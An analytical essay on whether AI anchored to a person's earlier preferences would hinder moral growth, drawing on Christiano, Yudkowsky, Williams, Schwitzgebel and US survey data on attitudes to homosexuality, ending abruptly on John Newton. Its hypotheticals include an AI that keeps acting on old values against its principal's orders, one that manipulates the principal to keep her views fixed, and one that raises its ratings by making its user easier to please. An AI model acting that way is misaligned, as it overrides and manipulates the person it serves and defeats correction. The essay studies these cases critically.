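# Does tying an AI to a person's earlier preferences block moral growth?

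## Why an AI might defer to what a person used to want

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a system infers a person's preferences from behaviour or feedback, treats them as fairly stable, and acts to satisfy them. The person an AI acts for is its principal. Principals change their minds, sometimes because of other people's influence, so even a perfectly loyal AI has to decide whether to follow their earlier or current preferences.

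When a person's current preferences conflict with her earlier ones, an AI could side with the earlier ones. This protects her against anyone who tampers with her wishes, but it could also block moral growth. Many people once accepted slavery or thought homosexuality shameful, and an AI that deferred to their earlier preferences would seem to have hindered them when they changed their minds. It might also hold people to their old ignorance or addictions. The strength of this objection depends on what exactly the AI defers to and what it does as a result.

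### The weakness in "whatever Paul wants"

The case for siding with the earlier person starts from competition between AIs. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, one that pursues some goal other than what people want, controls the other 1%. One might hope that humans would then determine roughly 99% of the long-run future, and Jessica Taylor had argued that they would. Picture the humans as 99 groups, each starting with 1% of the resources and no less skilled than the AI at gaining more. Nothing then favours the AI over any of the groups, so all hundred parties should finish with roughly equal shares. This argument only works if the groups can match whatever the AI can do. The strategy-stealing assumption is that they can, meaning that for any plan an unaligned AI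 could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous plan that wins it a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that her opponent could have used. Influence is "flexible" if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

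That last condition creates a weakness. If the AI gathers influence now and its owner decides later how to use it, whoever controls the owner's later wishes controls the influence. Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption might fail, and calls this one "persuasion as fragility". An AI built to make paperclips (the stock example of a worthless goal) has its goal stored inside it, but an AI whose goal is "whatever Paul wants" depends on what Paul thinks, which other people can influence. An attacker can redirect the AI by changing what Paul wants, without killing him or breaking into the AI. The AI then serves the attacker's ends as competently and loyally as before, and because it still obeys Paul, any check of its obedience will find nothing wrong. Paul could protect himself by not talking to people, but few people would accept that isolation.

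How bad this is depends on how persuasive AI turns out to be. Christiano lists slow change across generations separately, using the example of a sixteenth-century noble, and worries about it far less.

### Value capture

We can call what happens to Paul value capture, meaning that someone else's influence changes the principal's values and thereby makes the principal's AI serve ends the principal would not have accepted before. That influence can come from the AI itself. If Paul rates the AI by how pleased he is, it can get higher ratings by making him easier to please.

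Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a deliberately silly case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world picks a ten-second advert for one particular viewer. Five years later the viewer concludes that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. An AI that takes her considered conclusions as its standard has no reason to warn her against watching the advert, because by that standard the advert did her good.

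*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the real case of a 19-year-old who went to the Queen's residence with a crossbow, intending to kill her, after encouragement from an AI companion. It is debatable how much of that intention came from the companion, but the paper's general observation seems right. People experience such a shift as a change in their own authentic preferences, so their answer when asked is weak evidence of whether someone has manipulated them.

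The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" differently. In *Value Capture* (2024), it happens to an agent whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Her setting offers an explicit and usually simplified version of those values, and she comes to let that version dominate her reasoning without modifying it. His opening example is a couple on holiday in Europe who skip the opera and cancel dinners because they haven't reached the day's step count on their Fitbits. His 2026 book *The Score*, which he discusses in the Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, applies the idea to public institutions and everyday work. This kind of capture doesn't require anyone to intend it or to own an AI, and people often sign up for it willingly, as when they buy a Fitbit because it will push them. Nguyen counts brainwashing only when the victim adopts the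 outside value exactly as given. His definition therefore excludes someone whom a manipulator persuades to adopt a rich and personal version of a bad cause. But if she has an AI that then works for the cause, she is a central case of the kind of capture that threatens Paul.

### Two changes in one person

Imagine that Joan, who is 35 and has two children at school, has a capable AI assistant in 1985. It manages her savings, letters and donations. Like most of her neighbours, she thinks that homosexuality is wrong and that gay men shouldn't teach. She tells the AI this, and it donates every month to a campaign that shares her view. Over the next ten years she shares an office with Peter. She likes him, finds out that he is gay, and argues with him on and off. By 1995 she has dropped the view and is embarrassed to remember it.

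In 2004 a recruiter for a small religious fellowship takes an interest in Joan's savings. He has read everything he could find about her, knows that her mother died that spring, and writes to her warmly and patiently every week. By 2005 Joan wants two things she would have refused in 1985. She wants her AI to write to her representative in favour of letting Peter marry, and she wants it to move her savings to the fellowship and help recruit her friends.

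Joan's AI ought to help with the letter and not with the transfer. The two are hard to separate because both changes came through a person she liked and a lot of talk, and both feel to her like her own. The definition of value capture doesn't separate them either if "would not have accepted" is read crudely, because in 1985 Joan would have turned down Peter's cause as firmly as the fellowship's. It is better to consider what she would have accepted had she seen how the influence worked. Peter's influence passes that test, because he was fond of her and told her what he thought, but the recruiter's probably doesn't. To apply the test, the AI would have to know a lot about both men.

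### Anchors and their settings

An anchor is a record of a person's earlier preferences to which her AI defers when they conflict with her present ones. It is appealing because nobody can change what a person used to want. A recruiter who persuades Joan in 2004 can only try to falsify the record of what she wanted in 1985, and protecting records from tampering is a much more familiar problem than protecting people from manipulation.

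Other defences also bypass what the person currently wants. In the comments under his post, Christiano explains that he means the preferences a person would have on reflection, and he also mentions serving a hypothetical, more secure version of the user. A commenter, riceissa, replied that the reflecting user and the actual one would disagree about many things, so the actual user would probably end up unhappy. Anchors share that drawback. Their advantage is that the Joan of 1985 existed and said things, so the AI doesn't have to work out what an idealised Joan would think. However, the Joan of 1985 held worse views than today's Joan on at least one subject.

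Tying an AI to a person's earlier preferences still leaves most of its behaviour open, because much depends on the anchor date, the moment from which the AI takes those preferences. With an anchor date of 1985, the AI holds Joan to her prejudice, whereas with 2000 the letter goes out and the savings stay where they are. But only someone who already knew how Joan's story ends would have picked 2000.

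Preferences recorded on a single day are also a poor sample of what a person wants, and several sessions would make a better record. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, responses to the same pair changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and they changed more for pairs that involved more tradeoffs. Some participants seemed to be settling on simpler rules, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. An anchor from one afternoon would therefore preserve some answers that Joan would have reversed a few days later, and would give them the same weight as her settled convictions.

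*Constructive Alignment* objects to snapshots of a person's preferences in general, because they may misrepresent the person's longer-term commitments. That's true, but what Joan wants this morning is also a snapshot, so the objection applies equally to an AI that isn't tied to her earlier preferences.

The refresh rate is how quickly, if at all, the anchor moves towards what the person now wants. Put Joan's view on some subject on a scale from 0 (what she thought in 1985) to 1 (what she thinks now), which is a caricature but a useful one. Let *a* be the anchor, *p* her present view and *r* the fraction of the gap that the anchor closes each year:

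$a_{new} = a + r(p - a)$

With *r* = 0 the anchor never moves, and with *r* = 1 it catches up at every yearly update. At *r* = 0.05 it takes about thirteen and a half years to get halfway to a view she holds steadily. In 2005 it has gone 40% of the way towards her view of Peter, which is ten years old, and 5% of the way towards the fellowship, which is one year old. Because a slow refresh favours old changes over recent ones, it helps against a manipulator who works quickly but does very little against one who keeps at it for years.

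The person can also make a decision each time the anchor is refreshed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu sketch an arrangement in which today's Joan judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours and chooses whom to trust after that, by default herself tomorrow. Tomorrow's Joan does the same, and so on, until some much later Joan understands enough to judge the far future. In effect, the anchor is refreshed and inspected every day. The inspection can miss things, because on the day of the paperclip advert nothing happened that the viewer would have minded. Their tentative remedy is to compare her with all the people she might have become by watching other adverts that would have suited her equally well at the time, hardly any of whom care about paperclips.

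The effect also depends on what the AI anchors. Some of what Joan said in 1985 concerned ends, such as keeping her children safe, and some concerned facts, such as her belief that gay teachers were a danger to them. If anyone had asked, she could also have described how she changes her mind: she listens to people she has known for years, and she makes no decisions about money while she is grieving. An AI that anchors only her ends can follow her when she learns that the factual belief was false, which allows much of her growth. If it anchors the belief as well, it will keep guarding children against a danger that doesn't exist. Anchoring her rules for changing her mind would let Peter influence her and keep the recruiter from doing so, at least for a time, provided her rules were decent. A rule like "never listen to anyone who has left the church" could do the opposite.

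Ends and beliefs are harder to separate than they look. If Joan simply found homosexuality repugnant, that could have been an end or the product of a false belief, and she might not know which. People can also keep describing their values in the same words while applying them differently. Nguyen imagines an academic who would say at any point in his career that he cares about truth and understanding, but who comes to judge his work by citation counts and journal rank. An AI tied to his stated values would not detect the change.

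Last, anchors vary in how strongly they bind the AI. With a weak anchor, the AI reminds Joan of what she said in 1985 and then does as she asks. A stronger anchor might impose a waiting period, and with the strongest, the AI follows the record whenever it conflicts with what she wants now.

### What an anchored AI does when its principal changes

Joan's moral growth would be most restricted if her AI were bound absolutely to her 1985 preferences and those preferences were never updated. Even then, a lot would depend on how the AI behaves.

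The AI might decline to help with the new values. It won't write the letter or move the money, but it will still help with everything else. Joan can read what she likes, keep seeing Peter, write the letter by hand, and walk to the bank to move the money herself, so the protection is incomplete. But the fellowship doesn't get the use of her AI, and the AI's influence was the prize in Christiano's scenario. Her growth loses the AI's help, which is a small loss in Joan's 2005 but would be a very large one in a world where a person without an AI can get little done.

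An AI that keeps acting on Joan's old values does more damage than one that merely declines to help. It still sends the monthly payment to the campaign against Peter, although Joan has told it to stop, so her savings may fund a campaign she now opposes. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, and this one is not corrigible by the Joan of 2005. If the 1985 record contains a mistake, or the AI has misread it, nobody can correct the error. This AI does do better against the fellowship, because it can keep the savings where Joan can't reach them.

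Or the AI might try to keep Joan herself from changing, by shielding her from influences and pressing her back towards her old views. It screens out the recruiter's letters in 2004, and for the same reason it has been finding ways since 1985 for her to see less of Peter and repeating the old arguments whenever she wavered. The objection about moral progress applies fully here. The other two behaviours only limit what Joan can do after she changes her mind, but this one may prevent the change, so that there is never a later Joan who could object. It is also uncomfortably similar to what the recruiter does, except that the AI acts on behalf of the Joan of 1985 rather than the fellowship. Milder versions are much easier to defend. If the AI tells Joan that the recruiter has sent nearly the same letter to forty other bereaved people, it shields her a little and blocks almost nothing.

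Apart from the warning about the forty letters, the AI has treated Peter and the recruiter the same way in all of these cases. An AI that declines refuses both the letter and the transfer, and if Joan weakens the anchor enough for the letter to go out, the transfer goes out too.

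## The argument from past moral progress, premise by premise

Joan's change of mind about Peter is a small case of something whole societies have gone through, and the usual objection to anchors starts from the big cases. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Ordinary people in the past held gravely mistaken values.
2. The corrections required changes that their earlier selves would have rejected.
3. An AI anchored to those earlier selves would have resisted the changes.
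4. We probably hold comparable mistakes now.
5. So anchoring AI to our present or past preferences would preserve serious wrongs.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. If we had no serious mistakes left, freezing our values now would do no harm, even if freezing them in 1800 would have gone badly.

### Were people in the past really mistaken?

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) doubts that any society before ours avoided systematic oppression by race, sex, religion or birth, as well as needless wars and routine torture. He does not think the people responsible were mostly hypocrites. He argues that too many crusaders, colonisers and slave-owners spoke of justice and honour for all of them to have been pretending, and that many must therefore have had enormous blind spots.

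Williams admits that he isn't a historian and that this is largely his impression. But sincerity matters a lot for anchoring. If a slave-owner privately knew that slavery was wrong and carried on because it paid, he had decent values and ignored them, and an AI anchored to those values rather than to his orders would have favoured abolition. Williams also thinks that a man who supports genocide because of a false conspiracy theory is about as guilty as one who supports it on a false moral principle. He may be right about guilt, but an AI anchored only to ends could have accepted the first man's change of mind once he learned the truth. The argument therefore depends on people having been sincerely wrong about ends, and it is unclear how many were.

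The philosopher Nicholas Smyth's *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* raises another difficulty. Anyone who thinks that our ancestors got morality wrong and we got it right must explain the difference. Smyth imagines Suzy, who sees a stick in an aquarium and believes that it is bent. If a thousand people agree with her and one doesn't, she can dismiss the disagreement. If ten thousand people with normal eyesight disagree, she can't cite her eyesight as the reason to trust herself, because theirs works equally well. Some philosophers explain the moral difference by saying that false moral beliefs destabilise societies and so tend to die out, but brutal societies lasted for thousands of years. Others credit our ability to reason, which our ancestors also had. This doesn't make slavery acceptable, but it does mean that step 1 needs an explanation of why so many people missed what seems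 obvious to us.

### Would their earlier selves have objected?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000, and expects they would be horrified. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He asks, "Should the past have a veto over the future?"

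But people can disapprove of a change without wanting to prevent it. Christiano's sixteenth-century noble would have hated much of what later generations decided. If he wanted his own views on rank and religion to prevail, the following centuries went against his wishes. But if he wanted his descendants to make up their own minds, he got what he wanted, and an AI loyal to that wish would have had no reason to stand in their way.

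So step 2 depends on what people wanted for their successors as well as on what they thought of slavery, and some of them wanted to bind their successors. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. The states never ratified it. Williams notes that its purpose was to prevent a civil war, so it isn't clear evidence that its supporters wanted slavery to last forever. He thinks even the defenders of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong and refused to make slavery irrevocable.

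"Rejected" is also vague about how much the earlier person has heard. Yudkowsky distinguishes wishes a person would readily agree with once you explained them, wishes that would become obvious to her only after long education and argument, and wishes she would not understand at all. He calls this the "distance" between a person and what she would want after further thought. Joan's later view of Peter was at a medium distance in 1985. She would have rejected it in a five-minute conversation, but she accepted it after ten years in an office with him.

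### What would the anchored AI have done?

Step 3 is true of some anchored AIs and false of others. Suppose a Virginia planter has a capable AI permanently anchored to his 1820 preferences. By 1840 he has come to believe that slavery is evil, and he wants to free the people he enslaves.

If the AI only declines to help the slaveholder act on his new values, it won't draw up the manumission papers, so he hires a lawyer and frees the people he enslaved a few weeks later. That delay hardly counts as resistance, at least if human lawyers are available. If the AI keeps acting on its record of his 1820 preferences, it goes on running the plantation and pursuing runaways against his orders. He has changed his mind freely, but this doesn't help the people he enslaves. And if the AI has been hiding antislavery pamphlets from him since 1820, he may never change his mind.

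An AI not anchored to the planter's earlier preferences would also have run the plantation, just as efficiently, until he changed his mind. The harm from anchoring is whatever the AI does or refuses to do after that, plus any delay it causes in his change of mind. Anchoring also preserves good values. If a neighbour opposed slavery in 1820 and dropped his objections after marrying into a rich plantation family, his anchored AI would still refuse to buy slaves for him.

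### Are we making comparable mistakes?

Williams argues by induction that most societies have had terrible moral blind spots without noticing, and we are in much the same position, so we probably have some too. The Romans congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and kept slaves, and they had no way to see how much progress remained. Williams expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the first. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* reports the philosopher's version of the induction, in which past societies were wrong even where they were very confident, so feeling sure of our own views doesn't help.

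We can use our own moral views to condemn the past and then conclude that those views are unreliable without defeating our own argument. If we are right about the past, nearly every society has been seriously wrong and it would be surprising if ours were the exception, while if we have misjudged the past, we are seriously wrong now.

A relevant difference between our ancestors and us could break the induction, and Smyth asks for one. If people accepted slavery because they had never heard a good argument against it, that explains their error but doesn't apply to us, so it supports step 1 and weakens step 4. If people in every age instead believe whatever suits them, step 4 looks strong, but we lose our reason to trust our judgment of the past.

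Some explanations support both steps. People may tend to overlook the interests of those who have no say and whose treatment profits them. This would explain slavery, and why we see its wrongness more clearly now that the descendants of enslaved people vote and write books. It would also predict that we still overlook the interests of those who can't speak up. Williams mentions the hundred million pigs that Americans slaughter each year, which would be a catastrophe if pigs were even a hundredth as conscious as humans and the wrongness of killing depended on consciousness.

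He also has an argument that doesn't rely on history. Take fifteen independent propositions, such as that high incarceration rates are not a moral catastrophe, and suppose that we are 95% confident of each. The chance that we are right about all of them is

$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$

The 46% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the fifteen propositions are independent. The chance that all of them are true would be 95% if they were either all true or all false, and 25% if no two could be false together. Williams thinks 46% is generous to us, because the full list is much longer and some of the mistakes exclude each other. For example, we could be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both.

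Both arguments concern whether we are making at least one huge mistake. They don't show that our values are as bad overall as the Romans' were, so "comparable" in step 4 should refer to the size of a single wrong. Williams's benchmark for that size is about a million victims a year.

### From past error to preserved wrongs

Since we don't know which of our practices is the catastrophe, Williams wants societies that learn quickly and change easily. He dislikes the Eighteenth Amendment because it banned alcohol itself instead of giving Congress the power to do so. A later majority with first-hand experience of Prohibition couldn't simply repeal it. He prefers sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it. Tying an AI to a person's earlier preferences, if those preferences are never updated, likewise makes it hard for that person to change their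 values in light of experience.

But Williams also says that if we change things without recognising what is wrong, we are as likely to make them worse as better. So step 5 needs the unstated assumption that our later preferences will tend to be better than our earlier ones.

Step 5 also counts against AIs that follow a person's current preferences. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that technical proposals for alignment often presuppose that AIs should follow human preferences. If those preferences are gravely mistaken, an AI that follows its principal's current preferences does wrong too. Its advantage over the anchored AI is that it can stop as soon as the principal sees the mistake.

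### What "progress" means

Whether later preferences are better depends on the standard used to judge them. On a realist reading, a change is progress if it brings people closer to moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Williams assumes this reading, and all five steps make sense under it. Its practical drawback is that neither Joan nor her AI can look up the moral truth.

One could instead count a change as progress if we approve of it now. This makes step 1 easy to establish but leaves little of step 4, because our present values can't be far from the standard if they are the standard. We might still have our facts wrong or fail to live up to our ideals, but those are much milder worries. A commenter on a LessWrong post restating Williams's argument takes roughly this view, saying that people in a hundred years may well condemn us but that there is "no one true reference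 frame". This standard is useless as a guide for an AI, because a person whose values had been fully captured would approve of the change, and it would therefore count as growth.

The remaining option extends the test that separated Peter from the recruiter to what the earlier person would have accepted on reflection, once she knew the arguments as well as the facts. Step 2 then covers fewer changes, because only those the earlier self would eventually have accepted count as growth. But a perfectly consistent slave-owner might have defended slavery after any amount of reflection, in which case giving it up wouldn't count as growth for him. Smyth raises a related problem for the philosopher Sharon Street, who grounds morality in people's own attitudes. She might have to admit that many past defenders of slavery were as reliable about morality as we are, which he considers a very serious drawback.

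The argument against anchors seems somewhat stronger than it is when people switch between these readings. Step 1 sounds undeniable because we judge the past by our present values, but step 4 is alarming only if we use a standard that those values might fail to meet.

### Would any history look like progress?

Suppose that values wander at random. The people at the end of the process would still tend to see the past as a long approach to their own views. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, describes a society by 26 values, each on a scale from −1 to +1. Racial equality might be one, and sexual purity another. Let each value take an independent random step every year, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and ignore the ends of the scale. If *d* is the distance between a society's values today and its values *k* years ago, then on average

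$E[d^2] = 26ks^2$

The typical distance therefore grows with the square root of *k*, so the society of 400 years ago is about twice as far from us as the society of 100 years ago. Judged by the earlier society's values, the same history looks like decline, as it would have to Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800.

Almost any sequence of changes looks like progress to the people at its end, so the fact that history led to values we like is very weak evidence that it was heading somewhere good. But values that change at random sometimes move back toward earlier ones, so people may find that an earlier generation was closer to them on some issue. Schwitzgebel also notes that people in every age complain about the young.

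If moral change were pure drift, we would almost certainly hold seriously mistaken values, as step 4 says, but freezing our values would still be better than letting them drift. Suppose there is a true set of values and society is at distance *D* from it. After *k* more years of random steps, the expected squared distance is $D^2 + 26ks^2$, so on average society has moved further away. The objection to anchors therefore needs moral change to have a direction.

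Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008) makes the same demand. Examples of moral progress are easy to find, but it is harder to show that the process has a direction and to explain how people acquire an ideal they didn't have before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes an old teleological view that history moves towards freedom whatever people do. If that were true, anchors could at most delay moral growth, so the objection to them also has to assume that people can block progress.

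Schwitzgebel proposes a test of whether history tends towards better values. If it does, societies near those values should stay near them, and societies far away should move closer, with some setbacks. If values drift, trends should run in both directions and no value should be hard to leave. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's blog suggests a third possibility, that the first few random steps set a direction which then becomes ingrained. Within one culture, this would look like a tendency towards better values, so the test needs many cultures that had little contact with each other. Even convergence among them would show only that a value attracts people, perhaps because it flatters them, so we would still need some reason to think it was right.

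### Letting an early AI outgrow its era

Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) imagines a telephone to Archimedes, the ancient Greek mathematician, that transmits ways of thinking instead of words. If you tell him that women should have the vote, he hears advice to install a virtuous tyrant, because you repeated your culture's idea of good government, and the device replaces it with his culture's. If you argue carefully for equality, he hears a careful argument for the privileges of rich landowners, because you built your argument to reach a conclusion you already held. But if you have seriously questioned something your culture takes for granted, he hears a comparable doubt about something his culture takes for granted.

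Anyone choosing what to put in an anchor could use the same test. An anchor that recorded a slave owner's values would have preserved slavery in Syracuse. One that recorded how the owner comes to change their mind, and what they are unsure about, might have let them come to reject slavery, but only if they had doubts to record. The parable doesn't explain where a first doubt about slavery comes from, but it does rule out the answer that reformers were only arguing towards a conclusion they already held, since somebody had to turn against slavery without setting out to.

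Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a more ambitious attempt, in which a very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, were more like the people they wish to be and had a longer shared history. It would then act where those wishes agree. One stated aim is to identify in advance practices that seem normal to us now, as slavery once did, but that we would come to find horrifying. The extrapolated people could also replace the whole procedure if they rejected it.

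The extrapolation still has an anchor date, because it starts from whoever is alive when the AI begins. Nobody knows whether starting from the people of 1550 would have led to the abolition of slavery. Yudkowsky hopes people have enough goodness in them for such a process to find, but he takes seriously the possibility that 80% of humanity would turn out selfish and outvote the rest. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it, but he recognizes that a judge from 1800 might have rejected the world of 2000.

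He is more cautious about individuals. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend's decision should stand, because people are bad at predicting each other's considered wishes and too fond of meddling. He accepts that different precautions apply to a superhuman AI, and he would be much more willing to use extrapolated wishes to stop an action than to require one. By that rule, Joan's AI in 1985 would need a better reason to give her money to Peter's side than to hold back her monthly donation, though both would overrule her based on a prediction.

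Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to complicated targets. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends getting through the period of acute danger before making any lasting decisions about the future. That avoids locking in the values of one era, as long as whatever protects people in the meantime doesn't accidentally lock them in.

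### Which steps evidence could settle

Steps 2 and 3 are mostly empirical. Wills, constitutions and founding charters show how often people tried to bind their successors. Researchers could also ask people whether they want their grandchildren to decide a moral question for themselves, even if the grandchildren disagree with them. If most people said yes and meant it, an AI tied to their wishes about who decides would allow much of the change that, according to step 3, it would resist.

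Steps 1 and 4 mix facts with moral judgement. Historians can find out what slave-owners believed and whether they were sincere, but historical evidence can't establish that they were wrong. Schwitzgebel's test is relevant to the unstated assumption in step 5 because it could show whether values have a direction, but it couldn't show whether that direction is good.

Step 3 depends heavily on how attitudes changed. If attitudes to homosexuality shifted because people like Joan changed their minds, AIs that shielded their principals could have blocked much of the shift. If attitudes shifted because older people died and younger people with other views took their place, older people's anchors would have mattered much less, unless their AIs went on acting for them after they died.

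## How views on slavery and sexuality changed

Public opinion can shift because adults change their minds (within-person change) or because younger people with different views replace those who die (cohort replacement). An AI tied to one person's earlier preferences could have blocked only within-person change, unless it kept operating after that person died or controlled what children heard.

We can estimate the mixture for homosexuality because American pollsters have asked about it for fifty years. Nobody polled eighteenth-century Britons about slavery, so for that we must rely on the course of the abolition movement and the lives of people who left a record.

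### Fifty years of survey answers

The longest series comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), for which the research organisation NORC has surveyed American adults since 1972. *Public Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* (Smith, 2011) reports that views of sexual relations between two adults of the same sex changed little from 1973 to 1991. By 2010, 44% of respondents called such relations "always wrong", 41% called them "not wrong at all", and 11% gave an answer in between.

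Opinion hardly moved over the first eighteen years, even though many older Americans died and many younger ones reached adulthood. Cohort replacement shifts opinion only if the newcomers think differently from the people they replace.

NORC first asked about same-sex marriage in 1988. The GSS data below come from Demo Memo (2013), a blog on demographic data, except the 2016 data, which come from Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain*. Gallup's 1996 figure comes from Newsday, and its later figures come from Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026).

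| Year | GSS: same-sex couples should have the right to marry | Gallup: same-sex marriage should be legal |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 12% | |
| 1996 | | 27% |
| 2004 | 31% | |
| 2008 | 39% | |
| 2012 | 49% | |
| 2016 | 59% | |
| 2022 and 2023 | | 71% |
| 2026 | | 65% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because GSS respondents can also answer "neither agree nor disagree". But the rise is very large in both, and such shifts are rare. Rosenfeld notes that an earlier study of American polls from 1935 to 1990 found that the average answer to most questions changed little.

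Gallup (2026) reports that 78% of adults under 35 support same-sex marriage, against 52% of those aged 55 and over, so cohort replacement should still be raising support. If support has really fallen recently, some adults must have turned against same-sex marriage. The fall could partly be noise, since Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) gives a margin of error of four points for the latest poll, and a six-point gap between two such polls is only slightly more than chance would often produce. However, Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux describe a continuing decline among Republicans, and Gayety's *Support for Same-Sex Marriage and Transgender Rights Has Declined, New Poll Finds* reports that the share who find gay and lesbian relationships morally acceptable is at its lowest since 2016. Anyone who counts the earlier rise in support as moral growth has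 to count this fall as a loss, and anchors dated 2022 would have worked against the fall.

### Changed minds or new people?

Sociologists usually split a trend like this with a simple regression. They fit each person's answer to the year of the interview and the year she was born, and then divide the total change in support into two parts:

$\Delta P \approx b\,\Delta t + c\,\Delta \bar{C}$

Here $\Delta t$ is the number of years between the surveys and $\Delta \bar{C}$ is how much later the average respondent in the second survey was born. The first term is the change among people born at the same time, and the second is the effect of replacing older people with younger ones.

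The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach studied General Social Survey answers on same-sex marriage from 1988 to 2010. In GBH's *Shift in Gay Marriage Support Mirrors a Changing America* (2013), she says that 72% disapproved in 1988 and that disapproval had fallen by almost half by 2010. Her 2012 analysis found that people changing their minds contributed more to the trend than younger generations replacing older ones. Firebaugh and Davis (1988) had earlier found that both processes were reducing white Americans' prejudice against black Americans.

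To estimate the sizes roughly, we can assume that no American changed their mind about same-sex marriage as an adult after 1988. Demo Memo reports that 14% of baby boomers were in favour that year. Overall support was 12%, which suggests about 10% for people older than the boomers. Most of Generation X had reached adulthood by the early 1990s, when support was still low, so 20% is a reasonable guess for them. For millennials, we can use the 62% support that Demo Memo gives for 2012.

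| Generation (age in 2012) | Rough share of adults | Actual support in 2012 | Support if no adult had changed their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials (18–35) | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Generation X (36–47) | 20% | 51% | 20% |
| Baby boomers (48–66) | 32% | 43% | 14% |
| Older (67 and over) | 16% | 30% | 10% |
| All adults | 100% | 49% | about 30% |

On these numbers, cohort replacement produced about 18 of the 37 points by which support rose, and people changing their minds produced the rest. This is a high estimate for replacement, because it assumes that no Millennial changed their mind after turning 18. If Millennials' support had been 45% when they reached adulthood, replacement alone would have brought total support to about 25%, which would explain only a third of the rise.

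The 30% is roughly what we'd expect if, from 1988 onwards, every adult had owned an AI that perfectly shielded their existing views from change. That is the worst case, since an AI that merely declined to help with new values would have left people free to change their minds. Even in the worst case, support would have kept rising by about three-quarters of a point a year and reached 49% around 2037 instead of 2012. A 25-year delay is much better than lock-in, but many couples who wanted to marry would have died before they could.

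The delay could also have been longer. Millennials learned some of their tolerance from parents, teachers and television writers who had changed their minds. If those adults had been shielded, millennials might have grown up with views closer to those of 1988, as seems to have happened between 1973 and 1991.

### How rarely adults change

Comparing generations doesn't show how many individuals changed their views. Support within a generation can shift five percentage points because 5% of its members changed their minds, or because 25% moved one way and 20% the other. To tell the difference, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly.

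Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, did this with GSS panels from 2006 to 2014, in which NORC interviewed the same adults three times over four years. Suppose a woman gives one answer in her first interview and another in her second. If she has changed her mind for good, her second answer should be the better guide to her third. If she misheard the question or was in an odd mood, neither earlier answer should be a better guide than the other. Their model is

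$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta y_1$

where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the three answers and $\beta$ measures how predictable the third answer is. When $\phi = 0.5$, both earlier answers count equally and there is no sign of lasting change. The closer $\phi$ comes to 1, the more the changes tend to stick.

Of 183 items, 75 showed no evidence of lasting change. One of the more changeable questions was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview, and 147 of those kept the new answer in the third. About 129 would have done so by chance, which leaves roughly 18 people with a lasting change, under 1% of the sample. Most items had rates of lasting change that low, and views on race, gender and family were among the most settled.

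Gay rights was the most striking exception. All six items on it showed lasting change, and the ones on marriage and civil liberties for gay people showed the most in their categories. Public opinion on marijuana also shifted a lot in those years, but mostly because younger generations replaced older ones.

Kiley and Vaisey could have missed a slow change that affected the whole country, because if everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the shift goes into $\alpha$ and does not affect $\phi$. A rate of just under 1% every two years would also add up to nearly a quarter of the population over fifty years of adult life, if different people changed each time. Still, more recent work supports their findings, and *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* describes low rates of lasting change in adulthood as the field's general conclusion.

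Tying an AI to an adult's earlier preferences would therefore block very little change on most subjects, because she was unlikely to change her mind anyway. It would do the most damage on the few subjects where many adults reconsider at once, and some of the most important moral changes may happen this way. The person's age also matters, because on several survey items only respondents under about 30 were still changing their views. Tying the AI to her preferences at nineteen would interrupt her while she was still forming her views.

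### John Newton and British abolition

John Newton was born in 1725 and went to sea as a boy. In 1748 a storm nearly sank his ship, and he turned to Christianity. He captained slave ships on three voyages between 1750 and 1754, then gave up the sea because of illness. He became a clergyman in 1764. In 1788, at 62, he published *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, which condemned the trade and his own part in it. He died in December 1807, nine months after Parliament abolished it.

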